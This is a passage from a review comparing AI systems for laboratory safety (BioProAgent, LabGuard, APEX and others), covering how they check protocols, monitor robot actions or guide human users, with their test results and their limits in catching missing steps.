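Here $n_{\text{serious}}$ and $n_{\text{warnings}}$ are the numbers of serious violations and warnings. A program with no operations breaks no rules and scores 100%. Leaving out a step therefore does not lower the score unless a rule requires that step, and may even raise it.

In a separate test, BioProAgent repaired 90% of 30 programs with deliberate errors, while the three other agents repaired none. ReAct also got stuck in a loop when it had to keep working until its code passed. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the amount of equipment data in ReAct's prompt. BioProAgent replaces that data with short labels, so the labels may contribute as much to its success as the rules do.

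Removing the checks had a fairly small effect. Without either the scientific review or the equipment rules, compliance fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. On a larger set of 160 protocols, the score for scientific quality fell from 0.591 to 0.563. It fell much further, to 0.403, when the system could no longer clarify an unclear request before planning. This suggests that asking the user a question at the start can improve a plan more than reviewing it afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the protocols and scored their quality, but scores from GPT-4o followed the same pattern.

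Liu and colleagues say that BioProAgent almost never runs unsafe code, as long as the registry covers every physical constraint and the labels refer to the right equipment. The first condition is hard to meet because someone has to enter each custom machine by hand. They tested the system only in simulation.

### Rules that LabGuard tests before a robot moves

A check before the run can't account for what happens during it. A container may be fuller than the plan assumed, or a heater may overshoot its target temperature. *LabGuard* describes a system that, to catch such problems, tests safety rules against the laboratory's current state before each robot action.

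In LabGuard, a fine-tuned language model translates a written rule into six fields: the type of rule, the substances or objects involved, the condition to test, the actions it applies to, how serious a violation is, and how to respond. Software turns these fields into a small program called a monitor. During the run, when the robot's controller proposes an action, every monitor that applies to that action tests its condition. LabGuard then allows, changes or blocks the action.

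For example, a laboratory might have a rule against overfilling containers. If a 100 mL beaker already contains 80 mL and the robot is about to add 30 mL, the monitor would block the transfer. The language model finishes its work before the run, so it can't revise the rule while the robot is moving.

When translating rules from sources it hadn't seen in training, LabGuard's model was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule applied to, scoring 79.4 out of 100. But the condition it wrote matched the reference exactly for only 23.1% of rules. Some of the others meant the same thing in different words, and a monitor with an inexact condition can still help if it runs at the right time and checks for the right substances.

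In simulated robot tasks, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of runs with LabGuard's monitors, compared with 39.5% when a model without fine-tuning translated the rules. Both versions had monitors, so the difference shows the benefit of better translation, not of monitoring itself.

A second test comes closer to comparing LabGuard with no monitoring. The developers wrote 100 scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, and replayed them with different sets of monitors. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. Replays without the safety rules caught 7, and replays with rules that people had translated correctly caught 54. Translation errors therefore account for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses. LabGuard also raised about 7 false alarms, compared with 4 with the correctly translated rules.

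The monitors rarely interfered with ordinary tasks. LabGuard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps, and the robot's success rate stayed the same or rose. On one liquid-heating task, the rate rose from 33% to 47%, although success rates on such tasks varied a lot between runs.

In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, LabGuard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. The largest part of that reduction came from a filter that keeps the robot's speed and joints within fixed limits. The filter would work without translated rules, so at most part of the reduction came from turning safety manuals into monitors. The developers haven't tested LabGuard on a physical robot.

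### APEX watches a person work

Unlike LabGuard, which can block a robot, APEX can only warn its user. Lin and colleagues base these warnings on departures from the plan. For example, if the plan calls for baking at a certain temperature, the analysis agent can read the hot plate's display and report any difference.

The comparison is useful only if APEX has correctly identified the step the user has reached. In the first version, the tracking agent takes a majority vote over its predictions for several recent frames. APEX may ask the user what is happening if its confidence is low, or if the predicted step moves backwards or jumps ahead by more than one step. It first checks whether the history of the run explains the change.

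In the revised study, APEX tracked steps 51% more accurately than the baseline models, which often missed the final pump-down in reactive-ion etching (RIE). The published results cover 21 steps from photolithography, RIE and spin-coating, with at least nine headset frames per step. For a step with only nine frames, a single frame changes the accuracy by 11 percentage points. The overall average is more reliable, but frames from the same recording look alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of frames from separate recordings would.

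Lin and colleagues tested error detection on four RIE mistakes, including opening the chamber before it reached the target vacuum. Average detection accuracy was 96%. A more detailed breakdown covers 14 RIE scenarios, with at least 25 frames each. The 96% accuracy is a strong result for mistakes APEX could check against its plan, but it is less informative about unexpected mistakes because the researchers chose the scenarios in advance and all of them involved the same procedure.

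The timing of APEX's warnings also matters. APEX can catch a wrong power setting before the user presses "start", when the user can still correct it. If the user stops the etch too soon, APEX can warn them only afterwards.

Novices with APEX finished the RIE procedure in one session, while those with only the equipment manual did not. This comparison is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues don't report how many novices took part, and the charts of learning speed and completion in the first version of the study were conceptual illustrations, not measurements.

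The novices with APEX also had several advantages at once: a short list of steps, visual guidance and warnings about mistakes. An equipment manual is much harder to follow than a good eight-step SOP. A group with a printed copy of that SOP would have shown how much the monitoring added.

Lin and colleagues also compared photolithography patterns made by an expert, a novice using APEX, and a novice working without guidance. The published images are representative examples, so they show what is possible but not how often novices succeed.

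The researchers who built APEX ran the experiments and analysed the recordings themselves. Some of them work for the company that developed the headset software, and Jia Liu cofounded the company AIScientists. The fabrication expert's blind scoring reduces the risk of bias, but only for APEX's descriptions and guidance.

LabOS, which researchers at Stanford and Princeton introduced in 2025, is a second system of this kind. It monitors laboratory work through smart glasses and guides the wearer through a protocol, so it also needs the protocol to be complete.

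### When the plan has no step to compare

APEX's rule about jumps shows why monitoring a user against a plan can't reveal a step missing from the plan. Suppose the user skips step 3. The tracker moves from step 2 to step 4, and APEX may ask what happened. But if the planning agent had left that step out of the fixed list, the next step would be numbered 3. The user would move from step 2 to step 3 as expected, and the rule wouldn't apply.

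To find the gap, a system needs another source of information about what should happen. PRISM uses a model of the physical laboratory, while BioProAgent and LabGuard mainly use a set of rules. All three can also use a language model's general knowledge at some stage. How well this works depends on which step is missing, as the etching procedure illustrates.

If the plan leaves out the first vent, the next step is to open a chamber that is still under vacuum. PRISM's simulation caught similar errors involving closed lids, but to catch this one it would need to include air pressure as well as the shape of the door. BioProAgent would need an entry for the etching machine with a rule that the chamber must be at atmospheric pressure before it opens. With APEX, the user would discover the missing step when the door didn't open.

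A missing vacuum check creates no such obstacle, so a simulation of shapes and movements would miss it, as PRISM's missed the peeling step. A rule against starting the etch above 100 mTorr could catch it. Before the run, BioProAgent could confirm that the code includes a pump-down before the etch, but not that the pump will reach the target pressure. A system like LabGuard could test the pressure when the etch starts and so detect a leak. It would need a live gauge reading, however, and LabGuard's laboratory state, as described, covers the contents, volume and temperature of containers and the robot's position, not chamber pressure.

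The final pump-down is even harder to check. LabGuard tests its rules when a robot proposes an action, so if the plan ends after the user removes the wafer, LabGuard has no further action to test. A laboratory would need a separate rule for the state in which a run must end.

A system can enforce a rule about goggles only if it can tell whether people are wearing them. Rules about protective equipment make up 52 of the 812 examples in LabGuard's benchmark. But the hazard statements that supply many of its rules on exposure and protective equipment mainly become checks on movement, heat and the order of steps. A robot could pass all of these checks while someone beside it wasn't wearing goggles.

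A model's general knowledge could fill some of these gaps without anyone writing a rule first. In the first version of the APEX study, the system told a first-time user to wait for the pressure to stabilize before venting after the etch. That instruction isn't in the published eight-step example, so the guidance can apparently go beyond the plan. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to notice its own missing "open" commands in PRISM, and when Shao and colleagues tested general models, the models reported errors in many correct biology protocols. These results give a laboratory little reason to rely on a model to mention a missing precaution at the right moment.

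Written rules are more predictable, but they can be incomplete too. In LabGuard's replay test, 16 of the 70 unsafe scenarios needed a kind of monitor that its developers hadn't built, such as one to track reactions that give off heat. Even the correctly translated rules caught none of those 16.
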